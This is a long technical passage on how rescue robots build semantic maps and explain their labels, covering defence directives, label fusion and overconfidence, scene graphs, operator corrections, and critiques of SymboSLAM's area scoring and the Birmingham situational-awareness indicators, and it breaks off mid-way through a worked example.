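US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It binds the department and, through contracts, its suppliers. Hepworth and colleagues treat its 2023 update as the most commonly cited source for the definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not cover an unarmed robot that maps a tunnel, but it could cover a map that supplies target positions to a weapon, as part of the larger system.

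The 2023 text requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives transparent feedback on system status. It also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. For a map, evidence of compliance might include trials in which ordinary trained soldiers read it correctly under realistic conditions, and an audit trail linking each target position to its sensor readings. Defence departments revise such directives, so a contract should name the version it relies on.

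Australian sources put more weight on command. The Australian Defence Force's 2024 doctrine, as quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, lists the elements of command as responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. Colelough cites an Australian defence source for the view that machines cannot exercise command, and notes that the Defence Science and Technology Group names trust as a condition for keeping command over AI systems. The Group's 2020 report on ethical AI includes traceability among its main topics, but it is guidance for suppliers, since it records the results of a workshop and does not represent the government's views.

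The doctrine sets no test for a map. But if the commander remains accountable for sending soldiers down a corridor, anyone reviewing that decision needs to know which version of the map was on the screen. A log of the versions displayed would be reasonable evidence and simple to specify.

### Formal compliance and the power to disagree

The earlier warning that dashboards of confidence scores can meet a formal duty without letting operators contest a label comes from *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, which Anthony Longo of Tilburg University published in November 2026. He draws on earlier work that calls this a "transparency fallacy", meaning an explanation with no reviewer or remedy behind it. He bases his argument on a literature review, not an experiment.

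Longo distinguishes three properties that official texts often conflate. Transparency is a working understanding of how the data, algorithms and rules combine. The supervisor has it if she knows that the detector confuses hanging clothes with people. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards how the system reached its output, using records that nobody can alter undetected. She has it if an investigator can recover the image and the software version. Explainability means giving operators usable reasons, brief during the mission and fuller later. She has it if the screen shows that the marker depends on a warm outline seen twice. A system could have all three properties and still provide no way to dispute the label.

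The AI Act comes closest to meeting the objection, because Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to disregard or reverse an output. But a supervisor who rejects a marker without seeing the evidence for it is only guessing that it is wrong. If she wrongly accepts it, she may become what Longo, borrowing Madeleine Elish's term, calls a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the system who is blamed for failures that began elsewhere. Articles 13 and 14 do not protect her if the map is exempt from the high-risk rules.

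A robot could earn level 3 for users under IEEE 7001 by reporting that it marked a person on the map because the score passed a threshold. That explanation is true but gives the operator nothing to check. Traceability raises a robot's level on the standard's scale for investigators, but it mostly helps after the mission. Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap, since the "relevant personnel" who can explain a system might be engineers at a test range, and feedback on system status is not evidence for a particular map entry. The Australian doctrine establishes who is accountable but doesn't guarantee that person any way to check the map.

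Being able to contest a label has drawbacks too. A supervisor with two minutes cannot inspect forty markers, and she may overrule a good detector because a thermal image looks unclear to her. A sensible contract would keep both the label and the dispute visible. She should be able to open the readings behind any marker, flag its label as disputed and give a reason. The flag should then appear on every copy of the map, and the log should keep both the original label and her objection.

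## Choosing the form of the map and labelling it

Many maps have no labels for a supervisor to dispute. The form of the map determines which questions she can use it to answer, so a buyer should choose the form before discussing screens. The four main options are an occupancy map, a coloured point cloud or mesh, a map with labelled objects, and a scene graph. A robot usually keeps more than one, because labels and graphs need some geometry to attach to.

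### One room in four forms

Suppose a four-by-five-metre storeroom with one door opens off the supervisor's corridor. Inside, a metal cabinet has fallen across the doorway, and a gas cylinder stands against the far wall. The robot has looked over the cabinet into the room but has not gone in.

| Form | What it holds for the storeroom | What the supervisor can read | What she cannot read |
|---|---|---|---|
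| Occupancy map | Values near 0.9 along the walls and across the doorway, near 0.1 on the visible floor, and 0.5 behind the cabinet | The robot cannot get in, and part of the floor is unseen | Whether the obstacle is furniture, rubble or a person lying down |
| Coloured point cloud or mesh | Many thousands of coloured 3D points, or a surface of small triangles that joins them | A grey box fills the lower half of the doorway, and something tall and red stands at the back | Where else in the building there are red cylinders, unless she looks through every room |
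| Map with labelled objects | "Cabinet" and "gas cylinder", each with a position, a size and a confidence value | There is a hazard five metres from the corridor | That the cabinet is the reason nobody can enter |
| Scene graph | The same objects, plus "cabinet blocks door", "cylinder is in storeroom" and "door joins storeroom to corridor" | Why the room is closed, and what a rescuer would have to move | Any relation that the software does not look for |

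The supervisor has to recognise the cylinder herself in the point cloud, while software recognises it for her in the two labelled forms. This saves time, but the label can be wrong, so it makes sense to keep the coloured geometry or the camera images underneath the labels so that she can check them.

Early operator displays did something similar without any object recognition. Nielsen, Ricks and colleagues (2004), in *Snapshots for Semantic Maps*, observed that an occupancy map shows clearly where a robot can go but does not help anyone find "Bob's chair". In their display, the operator pressed a joystick button to take a picture, which the system stored with the robot's position and heading and displayed at that spot in a 3D view of the occupancy map. If someone later asked whether the patrol had passed anything suspicious, the operator could look at the pictures instead of relying on memory.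 They also proposed icons for places and objects of interest.

A snapshot cannot have a wrong category, because no program has classified it, and operators can see for themselves what it shows. But someone has to decide to take it, and it does not update when the scene changes. The trial reported with the display, which had 56 volunteers, compared a 3D view of the map with a flat one, so it does not show whether snapshots help.

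### From a picture to a label

Most current systems label an object by detecting it in an image, projecting it into the map, matching it to an object already there, and combining the evidence from several views. *TRACKGRAPH* (Hellesylt, Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this on board a four-legged robot at 7.5 images a second.

In the detection step, a neural network finds the outline of an object in a camera image. In many older systems, the same network also names the object from a fixed list. TRACKGRAPH uses a separate network for each job. One outlines everything in the image. The other, CLIP, converts a cropped picture of each object into a list of numbers that the software can compare with the numbers for any word or phrase. Both networks are slow, so in the main tests they ran on only one frame in 24, and a third network followed the outlines through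 the frames in between.

**Projection.** To place the outline in the map, the software needs the camera's estimated pose and the distance to each part of the image, which a depth camera or lidar measures. Many systems divide space into small cubes called voxels and check which ones fall inside the outline when seen from the camera. If the robot's estimated heading is off by two degrees, an object five metres away ends up about 17 centimetres to one side on the map, enough to put part of a "door" label on the wall beside it.

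**Matching.** The software must then determine whether the cabinet is new or already on the map. TRACKGRAPH compares position and appearance. For something the robot has seen recently, the overlap between the new and old surfaces must cover at least 75% of one of them, and the similarity of their appearance scores must be at least 0.80. When the robot returns to a place after a long absence, the test is looser, requiring 42% overlap, a similarity of 0.70 and a minimum combined score.

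Thresholds that are too strict split one cabinet into two on the map, while thresholds that are too loose merge two gas cylinders standing together into one. For casualties, merging is the worse error, because a rescuer may leave after finding one person. Hellesylt and colleagues chose their thresholds in preliminary experiments and used the same ones in all their indoor benchmarks, so a rescue team would need to check them on rubble.

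**Fusion.** Each view of the object gives its own evidence about the category, and the software has to combine it into one label.

### Combining several views

*SemanticFusion* (McCormac, Handa and colleagues, 2016) combines a labelling network with a SLAM system that tracks which parts of different images show the same surface. It uses these matches to merge the network's predictions from several viewpoints into one map. The merged labels were more accurate than those from single images, and the gain was larger on a dataset where the viewpoints varied more.

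The usual rule for merging is a recursive Bayesian update. For each category k, it multiplies the starting probability by the probability from every view:

P(k | all views) ∝ P(k) × p₁(k) × p₂(k) × … × pₙ(k)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The software divides the results by their sum so that the category probabilities add up to one.

With only two categories, it is easier to use odds, which are the probability of one category divided by the probability of the other. Suppose the robot sees a tall opening from three independent viewpoints, and the network puts the probability of "door" rather than "window" at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4. The odds for "door" are:

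- first view: 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.50
- second view: 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33
- third view: 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67

If doors and windows were equally likely beforehand, the starting odds are 1. The fused odds are 1 × 1.50 × 2.33 × 0.67 = 2.33, and the probability of "door" is 2.33 / (1 + 2.33) = 0.70. The first and third views cancel each other, so the result depends only on the second. If a building plan had made a door three times as likely as a window, the fused odds would be 7 and the probability about 0.88.

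The formula assumes that the views are independent. *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that slightly prefers one category, at 0.51, in 50 views from nearly the same place. The formula turns this into 88% confidence, although the 50 images contain hardly more information than one. This can happen when a robot waits at a doorway for a few seconds. If it mistakes a coat for a person, its confidence in that marker keeps rising for as long as it stands there.

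Calibrating the network's probabilities does not solve the problem. Marques and colleagues adjusted one network so that its confidence on images better matched its accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, counting every category equally, fell from 0.124 to 0.114 for image pixels but barely changed for the fused 3D map, going from 0.451 to 0.450.

They also tested other ways to combine the views. Simple averaging usually produced better-calibrated maps than multiplication. In the door example it gives 0.57 instead of 0.70, and it would give 0.51 for the 50 views. A third option is to count each view as one vote, which gives "door" two votes out of three. Averaging is too cautious when the views are independent and agree, but it is still the better default for a robot that often stops or moves slowly, because its views are seldom independent.

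Averaging the labels made their confidence values more reliable but did not clearly improve the robot's own performance. In 500 simulated searches for household objects, a robot using averaged labels succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the original version of the same software, a difference smaller than the statistical error. The stronger reason to use averaging is that a person will read the confidence values.

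### What the system must keep to explain a label

The fused number alone cannot explain the label. To answer "Why does the map say door?", the system needs records from each of the four steps:

- the cropped image with the outline, the probabilities of the leading categories, and the version of the detector;
- the time, the camera's pose and the measured distance;
- the existing object that the software matched, the matching score, and the next-best candidate;
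- the starting probabilities, the fusion rule, and every later change to the label, including changes by hand.

The system could then report that two views favoured "door" and one favoured "window", and display all three pictures. Recalculating the label without each view in turn, as described earlier, would single out the second picture, because the probability drops to 0.50 without it.

Current systems tend to keep less than this to save memory. In TRACKGRAPH, each object's entry holds its position, its bounding box, the tracks that contributed to it, numerical descriptions of its appearance, and whether it is near the robot's current position, but no pictures or times. Ali, Antonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Scene Graphs*, criticise ordinary scene graphs for storing one estimate of an object's position and size and discarding its uncertainty. Their system keeps a count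 of the measurements behind each object, so an object the robot glimpsed once stays uncertain. But it discards the measured points once the robot has moved on, and it takes each label from the detector as a single category with no uncertainty.

Pictures need not take up much memory. Storing five cropped 20-kilobyte images for each of 300 objects takes about 30 megabytes. A buyer can reasonably insist on pictures, even if the robot keeps them on board and sends them only when the supervisor asks.

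### Scene graphs and named relations

The survey *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026) defines a scene graph by its nodes, the part of the 3D map each node occupies, the edges between nodes, and the attributes of nodes and edges. A node's attribute might be its category or colour, while an edge's attribute specifies the relation, such as "next to", "contained in" or "controls". The nodes often form layers, with a building at the top, then floors, rooms and places, and objects at the bottom.

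The object nodes come from the four steps already described. To find rooms, one method takes a horizontal slice through the 3D map just below the ceiling, where there is little furniture, and treats each connected piece of open space as a room. Identifying the type of room or area requires a separate step. Edges between layers mostly follow from geometry. For example, a cylinder within the storeroom's boundaries is linked to the storeroom. To find relations between objects, many programs first pick out pairs that are close together, then use a language model or an image-and-language model to name the relation.

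This shortcut misses relations between things that are far apart. Rotondi and colleagues point out that some relations are also invisible. For example, a light switch's appearance gives little indication of which lamp it controls. In a damaged building, the same would be true of a valve and the pipe it closes. Errors in the nodes also cause errors in the edges. If the software has split the cabinet into two objects, it may report that only one of them blocks the door.

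Named relations let the supervisor ask questions in the terms she already uses, such as "Which rooms have a gas cylinder and only one exit?" A relation such as "the cabinet blocks the door" also conveys more than separate labels for the cabinet and the door, as in the first responders' example of the blocked ambulance. *Graph2Nav*, by Shan, Rajvanshi and colleagues (2025), found that adding object relations made a ground robot's searches for objects more efficient. This is evidence that relations help a planning program. They probably also help a person under pressure, but that has not been proven.

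Drawing the whole graph on a screen would not help the operator. In *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs*, Ray, Arkin and colleagues (2025) built a graph of an outdoor site about a kilometre across, with 314 objects, 15,944 places and 124 regions. They note that people find it hard to inspect such a graph directly, so they let the user ask questions in ordinary language. A language model translates each question into a database query, the database finds and counts the matching nodes, and the model phrases the answer.

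One 2025 model answered 77% of 100 test questions about the large graph correctly with this method, compared with 33% when it was given the graph as text. The best model tested reached 83%, and current models would probably do better. The method also helps with explanation because the system can display the query and the nodes it returned. The supervisor can then see whether "no people in the east wing" means that the robot searched the east wing and found no one or that the graph has no nodes there.

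A specification should list the relations the map needs, because a map can be called a "scene graph" without including them. TRACKGRAPH links each object to the nearest place and each place to a room, which is enough to answer "What is in the storeroom?" The paper describes no step that would produce a relation such as "cabinet blocks door".

### Choosing the vocabulary

A detector with a fixed vocabulary chooses from a list of categories set before the mission, while an open-vocabulary system accepts words outside any preset list. TRACKGRAPH stores no names for objects. If the supervisor types "gas cylinder", the software converts the words into numbers, compares them with the stored views of every object, and ranks the objects by their best match.

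This is very useful when something unexpected matters, such as a particular child's red rucksack. But a ranking always has a first entry, even if the building contains no rucksack. The matching score measures similarity, not probability, so a display should not turn 0.31 into "31% sure". It should show the result with its picture and the label "closest match to your search", not as an ordinary marker.

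Hellesylt and colleagues tested their labels on three collections of indoor scenes. For each point in the map, they compared the five best-matching labels from a large vocabulary with the reference labels. "Clutter" means the label belongs to something nearby, as when a cushion is labelled "sofa". The table leaves out two small groups, labels for lookalikes and labels for things shown in pictures.

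| Scenes | Correct | Clutter | Missing | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica: compact synthetic rooms | 50% | 23% | 2% | 17% |
| ScanNet++: detailed scans of real rooms | 35% | 15% | 17% | 29% |
| HM3D: larger and more varied interiors | 32% | 22% | 4% | 39% |

The best competing systems did only slightly better on the last two collections, at 40% and 37% correct. These figures are far below the roughly 75% that first responders said they wanted before trusting a label, though the two measures differ. The scenes were also ordinary interiors in good condition. But the robot found every object the researchers asked for in three real buildings, and the system found the requested objects in drone recordings from a search-and-rescue training site. Those were demonstrations without error rates, so they show that the method can work, but not how often it fails.

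A fixed list is easier to test, because an evaluator can count misses and false alarms for each category, but it can't label anything outside the list. For a rescue team, the sensible choice is a short fixed list of the things that most affect a mission, such as people, doors, stairs, gas cylinders and hazard signs, with open-vocabulary search as an extra. The list should be based on the decisions operators face. The mine rescuers described earlier needed to know whether a ventilation door was open or closed, so the label "door" would not have been enough.

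The level of detail is a separate choice. A graph could have one node for a cabinet or ten for its drawers and handles. A robot that has to open a drawer needs the handles, but a supervisor choosing a route does not, and the extra markers would make the cylinder harder to find. Detail also takes computing time. *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026) proposes a system that normally builds a coarse graph from a fixed vocabulary and switches to a detailed, open-vocabulary one only when the task requires it. This suits an operator too, as long as the screen shows which mode produced each entry. Otherwise she might assume that a coarsely mapped area has no small objects because the map shows none.

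Buyers should also check whether an open-vocabulary system can run during the mission. According to *OGScene3D* (2026), many recent methods that use language models can build a graph only from a finished map. *OGScene3D* adds objects and relations to its graph as the robot explores.

### Letting the operator correct the map

People are often better than software at seeing that four pieces of wall form a room. *Human Interaction for Collaborative Semantic SLAM using Extended Reality* (Ribeiro, Shaheer and colleagues, 2025) presents HICS-SLAM, which lets an operator add this knowledge while the robot is still mapping. The operator wears an extended reality headset, which places virtual objects in her view. It shows the robot's scene graph as a 3D model that she can turn or enlarge with hand gestures. To create a room, she selects its four walls and confirms the choice. The design allows for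 other structures, but the researchers built and tested the function for rooms.

The mapping program adds the new room's name to the display and stores the room as a constraint that its centre should lie midway between each pair of opposite walls. The back end then adjusts the map to fit this constraint together with all the robot's measurements. It gives the operator's constraint a higher weight than usual, so her input counts for more where they conflict.

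Ribeiro and colleagues tested the system on recordings from seven floors of real construction sites. On average, the software found 38% of the rooms alone and 95% with an operator's help. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and falsely detected rooms, rose from 49% to 97%. Without help, the software found no rooms on two floors, but every room it reported on the other five was real. In one case, it classified a set of enclosed rooms as corridors.

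The effect on geometry was much smaller. The error of the 3D map fell by at most 1.2% on six of the seven floors and rose slightly on the other. The error in the robot's estimated path fell in three of five simulated buildings, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Most of the average gain came from one building, where the error dropped by 77%. A team should therefore expect this method to improve the list of rooms but not the accuracy of the walls.

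The room figures also need to be read with some care. The researchers determined the correct answers by inspecting each site, and a person then marked the rooms, so the comparison mainly confirms that people agree about what a room is. They have not yet run a user study, and they do not report how long the corrections took or how much attention they required. The method also assumes a roughly rectangular room with four visible walls, and a collapsed building may not have one.

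Giving human input extra weight is risky when the human is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong walls can spread errors through the graph, and the confirmation step catches only mistakes that the operator notices. The system should be able to remove her constraint and recalculate the map without it. It should also mark the room as her contribution so that a colleague doesn't mistake it for something the robot measured.

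Correcting labels can be simpler. In a demonstration by Ray and colleagues, a user noticed that the graph listed a bag as a bicycle and told the robot so in a sentence. The system changed the label, and the robot then fetched the bag. Gruben (2026) found in a master's thesis on home robots, *Humanizing Robot Mapping*, that ordinary users could spot and repair structural errors in a robot's floor plan, though the repairs did not significantly improve the robot's navigation.

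### How labelling errors look on the map

A wrong label with high confidence looks the same on the map as a correct one. For example, a coat at the end of a corridor might be mislabelled with a solid "person" marker and a high percentage, and more images from the same spot raise the percentage without correcting the label. The supervisor can catch the error by opening the images or by checking how many directions they were taken from. If all 40 images came from one doorway, it helps to send the robot to look from the side.

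If the detector has no category for an object, such as a gas cylinder, the map may show the object as an unlabelled shape, or the detector may assign it to the nearest category it knows, such as "bottle". A supervisor who filters the map for hazards would overlook the cylinder in both cases. The legend should therefore list the categories the detector can recognise, and the map should mark solid objects that have no label. In open-vocabulary search, the same problem produces a plausible but wrong first result.

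After an object moves, its old label still looks current on the map. If a casualty crawls from one room to another, the map may show two people, and the supervisor may send someone to the empty room. TRACKGRAPH updates its 3D map only within eight metres of the robot and already marks objects outside that range as "historical". A display could fade those markers and add the time of the last sighting, if the system stores it. Even within range, the display should remove an old marker only after a sensor has had a clear view of the spot and found nothing there, because the casualty may still be there, hidden behind a fallen cabinet.

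Wrong labels can also damage the map's geometry. Canh, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* that they can introduce drift and inconsistency when a system uses labels to match objects or close loops. For example, if the software mistakes one red cylinder for another in a different wing, it could make a false loop closure. The record of matches is then more useful than the label's percentage, because it shows which two objects the software wrongly joined.

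## Judging what kind of area the robots have found

A commander dividing a disaster site into zones needs to know whether a street is residential or industrial, as well as which objects are there. People may be trapped at home on a residential street, and there may be chemicals on an industrial one. Labelled objects are evidence of the kind of area, and software can combine them by a rule and record which objects counted and how much.

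The research system SymboSLAM assigns each part of a map to a type of area. Another, from the University of Birmingham, instead scores the robot's surroundings for hazards, signs of people and similar features, then combines the scores into one number. Anyone can check either system's arithmetic by hand, but both rely on a neural network to label objects.

### From objects to an area type

*SymboSLAM* (Colelough, 2024) describes a mapping system designed for the Canberra region of Australia. Several robots explore while a neural detector searches their camera images for 56 classes of object. A robot drives up to the nearest object that does not move, measures its position and stores it as a landmark, with its label and the detector's confidence. A central program, the control agent, merges the robots' landmarks into one map, partly by comparing the labels of landmarks that are close together.

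The control agent then looks up each landmark's class in an ontology, which links the classes to seven types of area. Each link has a value for how closely the class is associated with that type. One class can have several links, since a bus stop may be on a residential street or outside a factory.

To score an area type e, the program goes through the landmarks in pairs. In slightly simplified notation, Colelough's equation 2 is:

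C(e) = Σᵢ Σⱼ [SP(e, fᵢ) × cᵢ + SP(e, fⱼ) × cⱼ] × [1 − d(fᵢ, fⱼ)]

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are two landmarks, and cᵢ and cⱼ are the detector's confidence in their labels. SP is how closely a landmark's class relates to the area type. d is the distance between the landmarks divided by the longest distance possible in that part of the map, so it runs from 0 to 1. A pair therefore adds most when the detector is confident and the objects are typical of the area type and close together.

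Suppose a segment of the map contains three landmarks with these invented values:

| Landmark | Detector's confidence | Closeness to "residential" | Closeness to "non-urban" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Bus stop | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Tree | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

The distances are 0.2 between the block and the bus stop, 0.5 between the block and the tree, and 0.6 between the bus stop and the tree. Counting each pair once, and before any normalisation, the scores are:

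| Pair | Added to "residential" | Added to "non-urban" |
|---|---|---|
| Block and bus stop | (0.90 + 0.40) × 0.8 = 1.040 | (0 + 0.08) × 0.8 = 0.064 |
| Block and tree | (0.90 + 0.12) × 0.5 = 0.510 | (0 + 0.60) × 0.5 = 0.300 |
| Bus stop and tree | (0.40 + 0.12) × 0.4 = 0.208 | (0.08 + 0.60) × 0.4 = 0.272 |
| Total | 1.758 | 0.636 |

"Residential" wins easily. But if the program removes the apartment block and recalculates, only the last pair is left, and "non-urban" wins by 0.272 to 0.208. Removing the bus stop or the tree instead leaves "residential" ahead. The program could therefore report to the commander that the area counts as residential because of the apartment block and would otherwise be "non-urban", so she knows which landmark to check.

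SymboSLAM's own explanation is simpler. It shows the area types on a map with the labelled landmarks on top, so an operator can see what is in each area but not which objects decided its type. Adding the removal test would take little computation, because the score needs only a few sums.

### Where the scoring rule goes wrong

Another advantage of a written rule is that people can find its faults by working through it by hand. If two more trees stand right beside the first, each with the same confidence, "non-urban" now scores higher, 5.380 to 3.914, although the apartment block is still there. Every extra tree forms a pair with every other tree, so common objects quickly outweigh a rare and informative one.

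Colelough found this problem at Canberra airport, where the simulated area had more trees than planes. He concluded that the method does not account for how informative an object is, since a skyscraper indicates a city while a tree could be almost anywhere. The planning map used as the correct answer also classed most of the airport as non-urban, which he suspects was an oversight. The airport therefore received one of the best scores in the study, although the result would not have helped a commander looking for the airport.

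The rule is also very sensitive to weak detections. If the detector's confidence in the apartment block were only 0.05, "residential" would still win, by 0.653 to 0.636. The block would contribute almost nothing, but its presence would create two extra pairs in which the bus stop and the tree are counted again. The threshold at which the detector reports an object can therefore decide the area's type, so the record should include it.

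Equation 2 does not quite match its description either. Colelough writes that the program penalises closeness between objects from dissimilar areas, but nothing in the equation lowers a score. Moving the tree right up to the apartment block would double that pair's contribution to both area types.

A second equation is meant to turn the scores into probabilities. It combines C(e), averaged over the pairs, with the share of possible pairs that support the area type. The operator sets a number a between 0 and 1 to balance the two parts, because some areas, such as deserts, naturally contain few objects. As printed, the weights are 1/a and 1/(1 − a), so both are 2 when a is 0.5. If all three pairs count as support, the residential area in the example then gets 2 × 0.586 + 2 × 1 = 3.17, which cannot be a probability. The intended weights may have been a and 1 − a, which would give 0.79. Even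 then, the results for the seven types would have to be divided by their sum to give probabilities. Until a maker fixes this, a screen should show the ranking and how far the top type leads, not a percentage.

### Where one area ends and the next begins

SymboSLAM also has two methods for deciding which landmarks belong together. The grid method divides the map into nine parts and scores each one. If no area type passes a set threshold, it cuts the part into quarters and tries again. It stops dividing a part when an area type passes the threshold, or when the part is empty or has too few landmarks to judge.

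The other method, which Colelough calls branch segmentation, grows areas outward from a starting point that the user chooses. It scores the three nearest landmarks, then adds one landmark at a time until the score drops. Neighbouring clusters of the same type merge, and a further step draws boundaries between the rest. Branch segmentation leaves ground without landmarks blank, whereas the grid can extend a label across places no robot has visited. Colelough regards the blank space as a possible advantage. It is an advantage in search and rescue, because the operator needs to know what the robots have not seen.

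Moving a segment's boundary can change the type of area the program chooses, even if the objects stay the same, because the program measures distances as fractions of the longest distance in the segment. If a block and a bus stop are 20 metres apart in a segment 100 metres across, their distance is 0.2 and the program multiplies their contribution by 0.8. If the program cuts the segment so that both fall in a part 50 metres across, their distance becomes 0.4 and the multiplier becomes 0.6. An explanation of an area's type should therefore show the boundary the program used.

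Distance may also be less informative in a collapsed building than in a city, because a blast or a flood can carry furniture from one room to another, while streets keep their layout. A team that adapted the method to interiors would have to test whether closeness still helps identify the kind of area.

### Ontologies for mapping

The ontology holds the assumptions behind each judgement. Colelough describes it with the usual five parts: concepts, such as "bus stop"; relations between them; attributes, such as height; instances, such as one particular bus stop; and axioms, general statements from which a program can draw conclusions. Someone has to decide that a bus stop belongs partly to residential areas, and an operator can inspect and dispute that decision. A neural network trained to classify areas directly would have no such entry to inspect.

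SymboSLAM's ontology combines its own knowledge of Canberra with parts of two other ontologies. One comes from *Onto4MAT* (Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass, 2022), which argues that people and AI agents need to share their understanding to work as a team. Its ontology for guiding swarms lets an operator express an intention as tasks and lets the robots report back.

The other is OntoSLAM, which covers the mapping process, whereas many earlier ontologies described only the finished map. *OntoSLAM* (Cornejo-Lupa, Cardinale and colleagues, 2021) lists 13 kinds of knowledge that mapping involves, including the robot's sensors and path, the shapes and positions of objects, and what can move. The ontology links each position to a time and a probability, so a program can look up where an object was at 14:07 and how certain that position is.

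To test OntoSLAM, the researchers wrote questions such as whether the ontology could store an object's positions over time, and turned them into database queries. OntoSLAM could answer all of them, compared with 87.5% for KnowRob, an older ontology for personal robots, and 35% for a 2013 ontology for merging maps from two robots. The test favored OntoSLAM because the questions came from the list of 13 topics it was designed to cover. None of the questions covers which image supports a label or why a detector assigned it.

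In a simulation, one robot mapped a room and stored the map through OntoSLAM, and a second robot retrieved it. This worked with two mapping programs and two kinds of sensor, and Cornejo-Lupa and colleagues saw no loss of information when they compared the maps by eye. Such a shared format would help an investigator read records from robots of different makes. But OntoSLAM contains no concepts for particular settings, so a rescue team would have to add its own entries for stairwells or gas cylinders. OntoSLAM also does not determine what kind of area a robot has found, and the study involved no operators.

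A buyer who cites a standard ontology in a contract still needs to list the classes and relations that matter for the mission, because the standard would not fill these gaps. *The need for the multiple robots ontology* (Olivares-Alarcos, Pignaton de Freitas and colleagues) argues that existing ontologies, including the standard IEEE 1872.2-2021, offer a foundation but fall short for teams of collaborating robots.

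### How well SymboSLAM worked

Colelough tested the system in simulations of six parts of Canberra, with three robots in each, and in two real districts, with a phone app instead of robots. The table gives the area maps' average precision, a measure of classification accuracy where 100 is perfect.

| Trial | Landmarks | Grid method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gungahlin, simulated | 3,694 | 48.4 | 38.7 |
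| Airport, simulated | 199 | 75.5 | 64.2 |
| Fyshwick, simulated | 152 | 29.0 | 72.4 |
| Kingston, simulated | 212 | 33.9 | 41.2 |
| Train depot, simulated | 167 | 8.2 | 32.0 |
| City centre, simulated | 429 | 72.1 | 80.9 |
| Gungahlin, field | 2,209 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| City centre, field | 833 | 19.3 | 1.0 |

The average was 49.7 in simulation and 7.4 in the field. A second measure, the overlap between the generated and correct areas, fell from 0.69 to 0.19. (The paper's text gives the simulated overlap as 0.57, but the individual results average 0.69.) Based on these results, the field version's area labels are too unreliable to justify sending people anywhere.

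Colelough writes that the branch method beat the grid everywhere except Gungahlin, but the grid also did better at the airport and in both field trials. He sees a clear tendency for results to improve with more landmarks. Six simulated areas are too few to show this, and Gungahlin had by far the most landmarks but only middling scores.

Even the simulated results depended on position data that a real robot would not have. The robots' position errors accumulated until their maps placed some landmarks almost 1.4 kilometres from their true locations. To test the rest of the system, Colelough added an oracle, a program that knew the true positions and used them to reset the robots' maps. The score of 49.7 therefore measures the area reasoning only with corrected positions. The phone app used GPS, which works in a street but is unreliable inside a building and useless in a mine.

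The labels were another weak point. The full detector scored 43.6 out of 100 on test images, and the smaller phone version scored only 17.1. These scores reflect both missed objects and false detections, so they are not the percentage of correct labels. A newer detector would probably do better. But Colelough also notes that his could recognise a building without identifying its type, which he hopes to fix by having the system read signs. In the invented segment, the whole result depended on knowing that the building contained apartments.

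The field trials do not show how much of the drop came from wrong labels, because the landmarks were also spread less evenly than the simulated objects. Much of the ground was off limits, so the phones collected landmarks mainly along streets and footpaths. Running the area rule on the same field landmarks with labels corrected by hand would help separate the two effects.

The claim that the system is explainable remains untested, because none of Colelough's nine measures involves an operator. They cover how the robots searched, how accurately they mapped and how well the program classified areas. An automatic scanner found 14 minor faults in the ontology and no serious ones, but a scan for errors in how an ontology is built can't establish whether a resident of Canberra would agree with the ontology's links between objects and areas.

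### Scoring the surroundings

The Birmingham system addresses the more immediate problem of recognising when a robot's surroundings need a person's attention. Tianshu Ruan, who also led the survey of first responders described earlier, developed it with colleagues. *A framework for semantics-based situational awareness during mobile robot deployments* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines four "environment semantic indicators", each scored between 0 and 1. An S-shaped function converts the raw measurement, called x in the table, into the score.

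| Indicator | Raw measurement x | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Laser noise | Variance of the noise in the laser map | 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 5x)) |
| Risk to the robot | For each hazard sign, its danger value divided by its squared distance from the robot, added together | 1 / (1 + e^(4.8 − 0.09x)) |
| Signs of human activity | Values for belongings such as phones and keys, added together and divided by how widely the objects are spread | 1 / (1 + e^(0.5 − 10x)) |
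| Radiation | Gamma dose rate in microsieverts per hour | 1 / (1 + e^(8 − 8x)) |

These formulas contain many human judgements. A phone or a pair of glasses counts for more than a backpack because people are more likely to have it on them. Ruan and colleagues chose the constants from experience and say that experts can change them. For example, a noise variance of 1.4 was enough to stop their robot from navigating, and the formula scores that at 0.88.

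An operator could easily misread some of the scores. Radiation of 2 microsieverts per hour, roughly what airline passengers receive at cruising height, already scores more than 0.99. The sensor can measure up to 100 microsieverts per hour, but everything from 2 upward gets almost the same score. The researchers describe a score of 1 as radiation that can damage the robot instantly, yet their formula gives nearly that score to the level on an airliner. They had only a weak source to test with, a uranium rock that the sensor could not detect from more than 10 centimetres away, so the formula's constants may suit that rock better than a nuclear accident.

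The risk score could be more dangerous, because it measures risk to the robot. Signs for poison, infectious substances and inhalation hazards fall into its lowest category. A supervisor who took a low score to mean a room was safe could send a rescuer into toxic gas. The researchers point out that the categories can be adapted to people, which would be essential for search and rescue.

A more basic problem is that the formula for human activity can divide by zero. It divides by the objects' spread, measured by how much their distances from the robot differ. That spread is zero for a single phone, or for two objects at equal distances on opposite sides of the robot. In a search for survivors, one phone in the rubble may be the only clue, so a buyer should ask what the software does in that case.

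### One number for the whole scene

The system then combines the indicators into a measure called situational semantic richness. It is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by a weight:

R = Σ Wᵢ × Sᵢ

In the preprint of the article, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) set the weight to Wᵢ = e^(Sᵢ / 0.99), so that high scores count for more than their share. Suppose the robot in the supervisor's corridor reports 0.8 for risk, 0.6 for human activity, 0.2 for laser noise and 0.1 for radiation:

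- risk: 2.244 × 0.8 = 1.795
- human activity: 1.833 × 0.6 = 1.100
- laser noise: 1.224 × 0.2 = 0.245
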